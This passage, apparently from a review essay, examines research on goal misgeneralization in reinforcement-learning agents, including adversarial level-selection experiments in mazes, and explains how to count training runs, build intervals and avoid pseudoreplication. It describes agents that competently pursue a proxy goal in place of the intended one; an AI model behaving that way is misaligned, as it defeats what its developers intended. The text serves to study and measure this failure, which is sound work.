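2. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because an agent that sees the whole level could in principle act optimally on every one.
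3. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in deployment.

Theorem 2 applies to every policy close enough to the optimum, so it covers every training run that produces such a policy, whatever its seed. It does not show how many runs will do so. In practice, adversaries must estimate regret from the agent's attempts and choose from a limited set of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens in proportion to the adversary's error and can also weaken when the agent sees only part of the level.

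### Results with few distinguishing levels

The experiments used three mazes of 13 by 13 squares. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, and the proxy goal is to go there. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Keys are scarce in most training levels but plentiful in the test levels, where a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting them.

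Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversary. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, stores 4,096 levels and favors those with the highest estimated regret. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels to create similar ones. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

Each adversary could use either of two estimates of regret. The practical one subtracts the agent's latest average return from the highest return achieved so far on the level. The other uses a search algorithm to calculate the best possible return exactly, which is feasible only because the mazes are small.

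With ordinary training, agents in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests pursued the proxy goal until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. The adversaries did better in most cases. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese with 1% distinguishing levels, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with the exact calculation worked in every maze at every share above zero, down to 0.001%.

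None of the main methods can find a kind of level that never appears. In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even when the original mixture had no distinguishing levels, but only if its edits could move the cheese freely or change the numbers of keys and chests.

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests are rare in that maze's distinguishing levels, so an untrained mouse seldom opens many by chance. The highest return so far was therefore well below the best possible return, and the estimate understated regret on those levels. As a result, the adversary did not favor them, and its extra flexibility seems to have made the problem worse than it was with the simpler method. Anyone who cites the results as showing that adversarial training reduces goal misgeneralization should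 add that this depends on the regret estimate, and that the practical estimate failed in the most complex of the three mazes.

The size of the benefit also depended on the design of the test. The agents receive their observations as grids of zeros and ones. In Cheese on a Dish, the designers used six grids for the dish and one for the cheese, to make the dish easier to learn. When each had a single grid, all the methods, including ordinary training, were somewhat resistant to goal misgeneralization. The extra grids made ordinary training much worse but had little effect on the adversarial methods. This shows that the adversarial methods remain resistant when the proxy goal is easy to learn, but the size of their advantage partly reflects the designers' choice of grids.

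Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked whether the agents had lost skill. In the two cheese mazes, every method produced agents that performed well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, agents with a low return on the intended goal had a high return on the proxy goal. The low scores therefore reflect competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

### Seeds and error bands in the maze experiments

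Abdel Sadek and colleagues used eight seeds for each setting in Cheese in the Corner, and the total computing time they report suggests about the same number in the other two mazes. They compared five methods, counting each pairing of an adversary and an estimate separately. If the shares of distinguishing levels rose in tenfold steps from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines, each maze had seven shares and 35 settings. Based on their reported run times, training one seed of every setting would take about 42 hours in each cheese maze and 58 hours in Keys and Chests. Using eight seeds throughout would take about 1,140 hours, close to the roughly 1,200 they report.

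In testing, each agent played 256 distinguishing levels for 512 steps per level, long enough for at least four attempts. The plotted bands show one standard error, so a reader who takes them for 95% intervals will be too confident. With eight seeds and roughly normal variation, a 95% interval would be about 2.4 times as wide.

Among the published interventions, this design gives the best evidence for a claim about the average run. It is less useful for predicting the next run, because a mean return halfway between success and failure could come from eight mediocre agents or from four good ones and four that always go to the corner. The single-seed maps of performance by cheese position do show where some agents fail to collect the cheese.

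Training for longer might in principle have the same effect as an adversary, because the agent would meet more distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later tested this with three seeds by extending ordinary training in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. With fewer such levels, 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the adversarial methods had achieved in 200 million. A 95% interval from three seeds would be more than four times as wide as the plotted band, so small differences in these results mean little.

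### Evidence that a count of seeds misses

How convincing these results are depends on more than the number of training runs, and the researchers could fairly object to a verdict based on that number alone.

Some effects are very large. Several groups have independently found that CoinRun agents trained without an intervention usually run past the coin. If an intervention produces agents that nearly always collect it, a handful of runs is enough to show that the typical outcome has changed. A study that reported a drop in misgeneralization from 30% to 25% would need many more runs.

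Consistent results across settings also add evidence. If an adversary made no difference, and a group compared it with ordinary training at five proportions of distinguishing levels, using new agents each time, the adversary's average would be better at all five only about one time in 32. This assumes that the comparisons are independent, which they may not be if the same seeds are reused at each proportion. Settings where every method succeeds or every method fails are also uninformative. Even so, a smooth trend across separately trained agents is much less likely to occur by chance than a single favorable comparison.

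Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured an intermediate step, how often each adversary chose distinguishing levels. The adversaries generally chose these levels far more often than they occur in the original mixture. The exception was Keys and Chests with the practical estimate, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. This failure supports their explanation of why the method works elsewhere.

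They also tested an adversary that searched for levels where the agent's return was lowest, instead of where its regret was highest. This objective favors impossible levels, since no agent can earn any return there. In Cheese in the Corner, in most settings, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the levels this adversary stored, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents failed even on ordinary levels. The researchers had also proved that this objective can permit goal misgeneralization.

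A theorem gives a reason to expect a method to work before anyone has run it, so a few runs that agree with the theorem are more persuasive than the same runs alone. However, Theorem 2 assumes a much better adversary than any that exists, and it doesn't give the probability that an actual run will succeed. The trends and the large effects don't give that probability either. They strengthen claims about the average run but provide little evidence about the chance of one bad agent in the next ten.

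### Interventions after training and on other kinds of agent

Another approach limits the damage without changing the agent's goal. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), by Tu Trinh and colleagues, uses CoinRun to study agents that detect unfamiliar situations during testing and ask an expert what to do. When the agent does not ask, it may still run to the right instead of seeking the coin. A drop in missed coins would reflect both the agent and the expert, so a fair evaluation would need to report how often the agent asked. Results could still vary by seed, because two agents trained the same way could find different situations unfamiliar.

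Researchers have also begun to test interventions on language models that learn to use tools by reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a reward for using tools only when necessary removed a learned shortcut.

### Runs, episodes and intervals

The table shows the design behind each main result. The last column gives the strongest claim that each design supports reasonably well.

| Intervention | Training runs per setting | Test of each agent | Interval | Claim supported |
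|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random coins in 2% or more of CoinRun levels (Langosco and colleagues) | "Multiple", number not stated | Levels with random coins, number not stated | None stated | These agents, with some support for the average run |
| Coin anywhere in the rightmost part of the level (Shah and colleagues) | Not shown with the plotted results | Average over 1,000 episodes | Averages only | These agents, with some support for the average run |
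| ACE with one human choice (*CoinRun*) | Not stated | 50,000 levels | None stated; about ±0.4 points for test levels alone | These agents |
| Adversarial training in three mazes (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | 8 in Cheese in the Corner; about 8 in the others, judging by computing time | 256 levels, at least four attempts at each | One standard error across seeds | The average run |
| Longer training in Cheese on a Dish (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | 3 | 256 levels | One standard error across seeds | The average run, for large differences only |

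## Why training runs, and not episodes, are the unit of analysis

The ±0.4 points around the ACE agent's success rate account only for chance in the choice of test levels. A short calculation shows how much each extra episode or run reduces the uncertainty.

### Luck in training and luck in testing

Suppose a group trains n agents with the same procedure and different seeds, and tests each one for m episodes on distinguishing levels. Let p_i be the true rate of agent i: the share of episodes in which it would pursue the intended goal if the group could go on testing it forever. Agents differ, so

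p_i = μ + a_i

Here μ is the procedure's mean over all the agents it could produce, and a_i is the run effect, the amount by which agent i differs from that mean. The run-to-run variance, σ²_run, is the variance of the run effects.

Nobody observes p_i directly. The group observes a measured rate y_i, which also depends on luck in the test episodes:

y_i = μ + a_i + e_i

An agent either pursues the intended goal in an episode or does not, so a single episode has variance p_i(1 − p_i), and the average of m independent episodes has a variance m times smaller. Let σ²_ep be the average of p_i(1 − p_i) over agents. Luck in testing averages out to zero for every agent, whatever its true rate, so the two variances add:

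Var(y_i) = σ²_run + σ²_ep/m

The runs are independent of each other, so averaging n of them divides this by n:

Var(mean of n runs) = (σ²_run + σ²_ep/m) / n

The number of episodes, m, divides only σ²_ep, so as m grows, the variance falls toward σ²_run/n. Only more training runs can lower that limit.

*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck et al., 2021) derives the same formula for reinforcement learning and estimates both variances on five simulated control tasks, with ten runs and ten episodes per run. On a walking task, the run variance was about 40 times the variance of a single episode, so testing each agent for 100 episodes instead of 10 would have reduced the standard deviation of a run's score by about 0.1%. On the task with the noisiest episodes, where the episode variance was five times the run variance, the reduction would have been only about 16%.

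Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give the decomposition in a more general form. They study classifiers, so a test image takes the place of an episode, but the reasoning is the same. They also point out that the sample variance of the n measured scores is an unbiased estimate of σ²_run + σ²_ep/m, provided each run has its own test sample. A standard error calculated from run scores therefore already includes the random variation from testing, and there is no need to estimate the two parts separately.

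Run-to-run variance depends on the task. Knopov and Shvai examined 25 of the language models that Sellam and colleagues had trained from different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.002 on one language task and 0.061 on another. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that the variance will be small on one task because it was small on another.

### Ten agents and ten thousand episodes

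A hypothetical experiment shows how much the choice of unit can matter. A group trains five agents with an intervention and five without it, then tests each agent for one episode on each of 1,000 distinguishing levels. The table gives the share of episodes in which each agent pursued the intended goal.

| Arm | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
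| Control | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The treated agents do better by 0.22 on average. One way to put an interval around that figure is to pool the episodes, giving 5,000 in each arm. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.83 × 0.17/5,000 + 0.61 × 0.39/5,000) ≈ 0.009

and the 95% interval is 0.22 ± 0.02. Reported this way, the intervention looks like an unmistakable success.

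The alternative is to use one score per run:

1. Reduce each agent to its measured rate, which leaves five numbers per arm.
2. Calculate the sample variance of each set of five. It is 0.058 for the treated agents and 0.028 for the controls.
3. Calculate the standard error of the difference, √(0.058/5 + 0.028/5) ≈ 0.131.
4. Multiply by the appropriate value from Student's t distribution, which allows for having estimated the variances from so few numbers. Welch's version of the method, which lets the two arms have different variances, gives about 7 degrees of freedom here and a multiplier of 2.36.
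5. Add and subtract the result, 0.31, from the difference of 0.22.

The interval extends from about −0.09 to 0.53, roughly 18 times as wide as the pooled interval. The data are compatible with both a very large benefit and a small harm.

Student's t assumes that the average of the five run scores is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when one agent scores 0.40 and the others score above 0.90. A permutation test does not need this assumption. Of the 252 ways to divide the ten agents into two groups of five, 44 produce a difference of at least 0.22 in either direction. If the intervention did nothing, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 17% of the time.

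The table below uses the formula to estimate the standard error of the difference between arms under other designs. It treats the variances estimated from these ten agents as exact, though five runs per arm are too few to guarantee that.

| Runs per arm | 10 episodes per run | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| 10 | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
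| 20 | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.066 | 0.066 |

With five agents per arm, increasing the number of episodes per agent from 1,000 to 100,000 does not visibly reduce the standard error. Twenty agents per arm with 10 episodes each would give a smaller standard error than five agents with 100,000 each. The number of runs a claim needs depends on the size of the effect as well as on the variance between agents and between episodes.

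Extra episodes do help when the experimenter turns each agent's rate into a yes-or-no verdict, as anyone reporting the share of agents that misgeneralize has to do. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained 30 agents with memory and 30 without on a small maze task, and counted a run as having "acquired" the task if its test scores passed a threshold twice in a row. Replaying the same saved agents with new random numbers changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. About three quarters of the variance in the verdict came from the test episodes rather than from differences between agents. In the hypothetical experiment, with a cut-off of 50%, the control agents at 0.48 and 0.52 are each only 1.3 standard errors from the cut-off, so a second test could easily reclassify either of them, but not the agents at 0.40 and 0.96.

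### Pseudoreplication

Pooling episodes is pseudoreplication, which Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, defines as "counting non-independent observations as if they were independent". Krishnamachari's example is a student who simulates a million network packets in one run and reports a tiny standard error by setting n to a million, even though the run is the only experimental unit.

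The term "pseudoreplication" comes from a 1984 paper by the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert. His definition, which *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects* repeats, also covers experiments that do not replicate the treatment, however many samples they take. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an example with one treated rat, one control rat and 100 brain cells from each. A t-test with n = 200 cannot separate the effect of the treatment from the difference between the two rats. An experiment that trains one agent with an intervention and one without has the same defect. No amount of testing will yield an interval for the training procedure, because a single run per arm contains no information about the variance between runs, σ²_run.

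*Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment, and the observational unit as the smallest entity that is measured. An intervention on training, such as a new reward or extra levels, applies to a whole training run, so the run is the experimental unit. All episodes of the finished agent share that intervention, so an episode is only an observational unit.

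This test also settles less obvious cases. Two checkpoints from one run (copies of the agent saved at different points in training) share their initial weights and most of their experience, so they do not count as two runs. The October 2026 paper *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* follows this rule. It labels an average over late checkpoints as a within-run average and uses its 10 training seeds as the independent units. Several agents fine-tuned from one pretrained model share that model's quirks. Knopov and Shvai argue that a run must include every random stage that the compared methods would repeat. An experimenter who fine-tunes five copies of one pretrained model learns how the intervention works on that model, but not necessarily how it works on other models of that kind.

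Survey statisticians measure the damage with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates a variance. For clusters of B observations each,

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In the hypothetical experiment ρ is about 0.38 for the treated agents, so the design effect is about 380 and 5,000 episodes are worth about 13 independent ones. For the controls, ρ is about 0.12 and the 5,000 episodes are worth about 43. A small correlation is enough to do this when each agent plays 1,000 episodes.

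Real experiments can have correlations at least this high. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of prediction methods on eight tasks with 50 seeds each, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.675 between results from the same task. Its 400 results therefore carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. The unit of analysis depends on what the conclusion is meant to cover. The researchers wanted a conclusion about tasks, so the tasks were the units and the seeds were repeated measurements.

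Pseudoreplication makes a nominal 95% interval miss the true difference far more than 5% of the time. If the variances in the hypothetical experiment were exact, the pooled interval of ±0.02 would contain the true difference about one time in ten. Knopov and Shvai simulated the same mistake by resampling test images while keeping the trained models fixed. When differences between runs were large, the intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. Adding more runs did not help, because it narrowed the intervals without accounting for variation between runs, the main source of uncertainty.

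Pseudoreplication, or counting nested measurements as independent replicates, has long been common in other fields that work with nested data. *What is the optimum design for my animal experiment?* describes a survey of animal studies in which researchers applied treatments at one level, such as the parent, and took measurements at another, such as the offspring. Half of the studies had pseudoreplication, and only 22% had genuine replication.

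### Resampling runs and then episodes

Krishnamachari recommends one score per run as the safe default, and the method is hard to get wrong. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* notes that reducing the data to one value per unit often gives the same answer as a more complicated model. But using one score per run discards information when agents have played very different numbers of episodes, and the t interval suits averages better than statistics such as medians or ratios.

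A two-level bootstrap handles such statistics. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data with replacement and seeing how much the result moves. With two levels, the steps for the hypothetical experiment are:

1. Draw five runs at random, with replacement, from the five treated runs, and do the same for the controls. Some agents will appear twice or more and others will not appear.
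2. For each run drawn, draw 1,000 episodes with replacement from that run's own episodes.
3. Calculate each drawn run's rate, average the rates within each arm, and subtract.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as the interval.

The bootstrap interval is roughly −0.04 to 0.42. Like the t interval, it includes zero, but it is about a quarter narrower, and the extra precision is spurious. Knopov and Shvai note that the bootstrap understates the variance of a mean of n values by a factor of (n − 1)/n, which is 0.8 for five runs. Unlike Student's t, the bootstrap percentiles also don't account for the variance being estimated from so few runs.

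The problem is severe with two runs per arm. If luck in testing is negligible, the interval extends from the smallest to the largest difference between a treated run and a control run. Knopov and Shvai show that this interval contains zero only two thirds of the time when there is no true difference between the procedures. In their simulations with large run effects, coverage was about 84% with two runs and 94% to 95% with five to eight. When the runs' answers on individual test items were very highly correlated, coverage was still only about 90% with five runs. They recommend the t interval for three runs or fewer.

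Step 2 matters little when each agent has played 1,000 episodes. With only a few episodes per run, it makes the interval too wide, because the measured rates already include random variation from testing and resampling the episodes adds it again. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated texts by many writers, which have the same structure as episodes by many agents. With 20 writers and about 30 texts each, Anglin's version of the two-level bootstrap had 94.7% coverage, against 91.7% for a version that resampled writers but kept all their texts. With about three texts per writer, the two-level version's intervals were too wide. Anglin's versions add one artificial writer, with one success and one failure, to keep the intervals from collapsing when rates are close to 0 or 1. The same adjustment would suit an intervention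 whose agents nearly all score above 95%.

Ignoring variation between training runs can change a published conclusion. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of models that learn from long records of people and households, one effect measured +0.0037. When the researchers averaged their five seeds and resampled only the households, the interval was 0.0004 to 0.0075, which excludes zero. Resampling the seeds as well widened the interval to −0.0031 to 0.0128, and they reported no effect. Sellam and colleagues proposed a similar method for language models, the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the finite test set, and released a Python library for it.

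None of these methods can account for a kind of agent that is missing from the sample. If 20% of treated runs produce an agent like the one that scored 0.40, a sample of five runs will contain no such agent about a third of the time. The scores would then all be above 0.90, and the t interval and the bootstrap interval would both be narrow. Knopov and Shvai therefore advise checking the individual run scores for outright failures before analyzing the mean, and estimating the frequency of those failures separately.

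### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model fits all the episodes at once while recognizing that they come in groups. Its simplest form for the outcome of episode j by agent i is

y_ij = β₀ + β₁T_i + a_i + e_ij

T_i is 1 if agent i had the intervention and 0 otherwise, so β₁ is the effect of the intervention. β₁ is called a fixed effect because it is a single unknown number, and a_i is called a random effect because each new run draws a new value from a distribution. To fit the model, an experimenter makes a table with one row per episode and columns for the outcome, arm and run, then uses software to estimate β₁ and the two variances together. For yes-or-no outcomes, experimenters usually use a logistic version, which models the logarithm of the odds with the same sum.

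*DECoVaC* (2019) describes this approach for machine learning experiments, with the random seed as a random effect. It uses the R package lme4, tests whether the seed term significantly improves the fit, and corrects the degrees of freedom for small samples. The correction is essential here because, without it, the software may test β₁ against a normal distribution, as if the variance between runs were known exactly.

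In a balanced design, with equal numbers of runs and episodes in each arm, the linear model with this correction gives the same interval as an ordinary t-test on the run scores. For the ten hypothetical agents that is −0.08 to 0.52, slightly narrower than Welch's interval because the model assumes that the two arms have the same run-to-run variance. Without a_i, the model pools the episodes again and the interval shrinks to about ±0.02. Mixed-effects models are worth the added complexity when some agents have played many more episodes than others, or when levels differ in difficulty. But they assume that run effects follow a normal distribution, which poorly describes a procedure that usually works and occasionally fails badly.

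### When every agent plays the same levels

The derivation assumed that each agent had its own sample of test levels. Experimenters usually test every agent on the same levels, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did with their 1,000 levels. If those levels happen to be easy, all the agents' scores rise together, so the scores are no longer independent draws around μ.

Testing both arms on the same maps is mostly an advantage when comparing them. Reveron-Fonseca split the variance into four parts: differences between seeds, differences between maps, cases where a particular agent did unusually well or badly on a particular map, and random variation when the same agent replayed the same map. For the agents without memory, the variance between maps was nearly 30 times the variance between seeds. Subtracting one arm's score from the other's cancels the differences between maps, because they are the same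 for both arms.

The map term does not cancel if the claim is about the score itself on new maps. With 64 test maps, this term alone leaves an uncertainty of about ±7 points in the average score of the agents without memory, and training more of them would not reduce it. For the difference between the two kinds of agent, narrowing the 95% interval to ±5 points would take 21 seeds if the claim covered only the same 64 maps, but 178 if it covered new maps. Reveron-Fonseca recommends more test maps for claims about new maps.

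If each run has its own fresh set of levels, luck with levels averages out across runs too. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives the variance for this design, with m seeds, K environments per seed and N trajectories per environment:

σ²_seed/m + σ²_env/(mK) + σ²_traj/(mKN)

All three terms have m in the denominator, so adding seeds reduces each of them. However, the comparison between arms is noisier because the two arms no longer use the same levels.

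Knopov and Shvai show that the run-score method remains valid with a shared test set, but the interval then describes the difference between the two procedures on that particular set of levels. Adding a separate variance for the test items would overstate the uncertainty. On one language task, all 25 models gave the correct answer on the same 82% of the examples, so their scores varied less than they would have on independent test samples. Adding the item variance would have increased the recommended number of runs per method from 5 to 20.

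The difference could still be specific to the chosen levels. Suppose an intervention works well when the coin is near the agent's starting point, and the test set happens to contain many such levels. Every treated run will benefit, so the run scores will agree closely and the interval will be narrow. More runs on the same levels would not reveal the problem. Resampling the levels as well as the runs accounts for this source of error, if the levels are a random sample from the kind the claim covers. In each repetition, the experimenter should draw one set of levels and use it for every selected agent in both arms, so that the comparison is fair. If the levels all come from one generator with its own quirks, only a test in another environment would show whether the difference depends on them.

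Tests of language models have the same structure, with prompts in place of levels. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each test question with its paraphrases and all the model's answers to them, and counts each group as one unit. In one measurement, this reduced 195 rows to 75 units. Grouping protects the conclusion against an odd choice of questions, but it does not replace retraining the model.

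### Claims about one fixed agent

Episodes are the right unit when the claim concerns one finished agent. A company about to release the treated agent from Run 5 wants to know the rate at which that agent pursues the intended goal, and the run effect a_5 is part of that rate, not noise. The agent's measured rate of 0.96 over 1,000 levels has a 95% interval of about ±1.2 points, and more episodes would narrow that interval toward zero.

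*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) separates evaluating systems from evaluating methods for the same reason, and Knopov and Shvai agree that resampling only the test items is valid for comparing two fixed models. In the hypothetical experiment, pooling was wrong because the group wanted to know what the intervention does. If the group had asked only whether these five treated agents did better, on average, than these five controls, ±0.02 would have been the right interval.

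Even when a single agent is being evaluated, if it makes several attempts at each level, attempts at the same level resemble each other, so the level becomes the unit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' 256 levels, with at least four attempts at each, would count as 256 observations of each agent rather than a thousand or more. The test levels also have to resemble those the agent will encounter after release. A company that picks the best of five agents by their test scores should test the winner again on new levels, because the highest of five scores is probably partly due to luck.

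The interval also expires when the company retrains the agent, since a new seed could produce one like Run 4.

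## Re-analyses of reinforcement learning benchmarks: interval estimates and aggregate metrics

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into the problem of lucky and unlucky seeds while comparing the scores of training algorithms, several years before Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in their goal misgeneralization experiments. The benchmark researchers responded with better intervals and averages that leave out extreme runs. Most of their advice also applies to goal misgeneralization, but the best-known of these averages can leave out the runs that misgeneralize.

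### Ten runs of one algorithm

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves looked as if they came from two different algorithms, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016.

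That p-value is too small to take literally. With five run scores in each group, a permutation test cannot give a p-value below 2/252, or about 0.008, even if every run in one group beats every run in the other. Henderson and colleagues averaged their t-test over all of training. Still, the gap between the curves was large, and a team that labeled one group "new method" could have reported an improvement where none existed.

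According to *How Many Random Seeds?*, every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own paper. They declined to recommend a specific number of runs but suggested that power analysis might give a general idea of how many are needed.

### A hundred runs per game

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that 3 to 10 runs per task were still the norm, mostly because of the computing time required. Under the standard protocol, five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

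Agarwal and colleagues used Atari 100k, a benchmark that needs less computation and gives an agent two to three hours of play to learn each of 26 games. They trained five recent algorithms 100 times per game. With additional runs, the total was 18,200, which took at least 2,400 days of processor time. They scaled every score so that random play earned 0 and an average human earned 1.

They could then simulate research groups with smaller budgets by drawing a few of the 100 runs for each game at random and calculating the result a group with only those runs would have published. They repeated this 100,000 times. The published result was usually the median, across games, of each game's average over its runs.

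These medians varied so much that several published ones were far above or below the algorithm's expected median. The algorithm DER was probably better than OTR, although the published figures ranked OTR higher. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a reliable median needs 50 to 100 runs per game, rather than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough.

They also compared an algorithm with a copy of itself after inflating the copy's scores by a known percentage. With medians, 25 runs were enough to establish an improvement of 25%, but an improvement of 10% took 100. When they did not inflate the scores, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%.

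Too few runs can also hide a real improvement. With 5 to 15 runs, the interval for the difference between DER and a better algorithm, SPR, included zero, and only further runs established the improvement. Agarwal and colleagues therefore advise against reading "not statistically significant" as "no effect". They recommend an interval for the difference itself, because two algorithms' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. A report that an intervention failed to reduce goal misgeneralization in five runs should be read as cautiously as a report that it succeeded.

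Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice on the same 100 seeds, and the two sets of scores were barely correlated, because calculations on graphics processors do not always run in the same order. A seed number may therefore not be enough to reproduce a particular misgeneralizing agent, so researchers who find an interesting one should save its weights.

### Tools for a handful of runs

Few groups can afford 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues proposed ways to get more from ten.

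They recommend a stratified bootstrap interval. It works like the two-level bootstrap, except that the experimenter resamples runs separately within each game, does not resample episodes, and calculates the overall statistic from all the games together.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the method on 200 runs of DER per game. They treated the result from all 200 runs as the true value, drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs from them, and counted how often the interval contained that value. Coverage was close to 95% with 10 runs per game but too low with three.

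"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends summarizing scores with the interquartile mean (IQM). The experimenter pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A single game with an enormous score can dominate a mean but not the IQM. The IQM uses far more of the data than a median does, so the experimenter needs fewer runs to detect a given improvement.

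A performance profile shows the whole distribution. For each score τ, it plots the proportion of runs that did better than τ:

F(τ) = (1/MN) Σ 1[x_mn > τ]

Here x_mn is the score of run n on task m, there are M tasks with N runs each, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of algorithm X beats a run of algorithm Y on the same task. The experimenter compares every run of X with every run of Y, counts a win as 1 and a tie as ½, and averages over all pairs and then over tasks.

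Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to published results. On six robot-control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the algorithms their developers said they improved on. In results from ten runs per game on Procgen, the suite that includes CoinRun, UCB-DrAC had only a 40% to 50% chance of beating prioritized level replay, although its developers had reported that it was better. Several other methods had a 50% to 70% chance of beating the methods they were reported to improve on.

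A probability near one half can mean something different for goal misgeneralization. Suppose each agent either always gets the coin or always runs past it. Counting ties as ½, the probability of improvement is then

½ + (f_control − f_treated)/2

where f is the misgeneralizing share in each group. An intervention that lowered the share from 15% to zero would score 57.5%, which sounds like a coin toss, although it had eliminated the failure. The measure is suitable for asking which of two algorithms usually scores higher, but not for asking how often something goes wrong.

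### One environment instead of 26

The bootstrap's good coverage with ten runs depends on having many tasks. Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores, while an experiment on CoinRun gives one score per run. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs for coverage near 95%, and for many games even 30 were too few. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used eight seeds per maze, well short of that.

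An interval from resampled runs also applies only to the tasks in the experiment. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well, to estimate how an algorithm would do on a different set, the intervals became much wider. Resampling tasks in this way is not useful when an experiment has only three mazes.

A larger study of offline learning, in which a program learns from recordings of behavior without acting itself, shows more clearly how much the choice of tasks matters. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, compared ten algorithms on 57 sets of recordings of simulated robots and other continuous-control tasks. In random subsets of 10 to 15 sets, about as many as earlier papers had used, the winner differed from the overall winner 20% to 25% of the time. In subsets of 25, it differed about 10% of the time. They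 also found that changing an algorithm's settings, such as the learning rate, usually altered its score more than changing the seed did. An interval across seeds accounts for neither source of variation, so a narrow interval from one maze supports a claim only about that maze with those settings.

### Intervals when scores are skewed

Standard intervals can also fail within a single task if a procedure usually works but occasionally does very badly. Patterson and colleagues give the example of DQN, a widely used algorithm, on a small navigation task called PuddleWorld, where most agents did well but roughly 5% did very badly.

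Since 5% of the agents are bad, ten runs include none of them with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Patterson and colleagues took such a sample and calculated several intervals for the mean. Four of the intervals lay above the true mean, estimated from 250 runs. Neither Student's t nor the percentile bootstrap could account for the bad agents, because the sample contained none.

An interval based on the sample Bernstein bound did contain the true mean. This bound assumes almost nothing about the distribution except a known range of possible scores, and it allows for possible bad runs that have not yet been observed. The resulting interval is wide, covering most of the range of possible means in the PuddleWorld example. Detecting a difference between DQN and another algorithm took up to 1,000 runs with the Bernstein interval and only 30 with the percentile bootstrap.

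I would not read this as a reason always to choose the bootstrap.

The 30 runs were enough here because a failure that occurs in 5% of runs usually appears at least once in 30. Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals in this example, and 30 gave an accurate average. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs would need many more.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, makes the same point using 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean on either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Beyond five, extra seeds narrowed the interval only slightly on most tasks. But the paper warns that with few seeds, results on a task can look settled when they are not, with no sign of this in the interval.

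### Three bad runs in twenty

Suppose a group trains 20 agents with an intervention and scores each on distinguishing levels, from 0 for never getting the coin to 10 for always getting it. Seventeen agents score 10, and the other three run past the coin every time and score 0.

The mean of the 20 scores is 8.5. To calculate the interquartile mean (IQM), the group discards the five lowest scores, which include all three zeros, and the five highest. The ten remaining scores are all 10, so the IQM is 10, the same as for a procedure that never fails.

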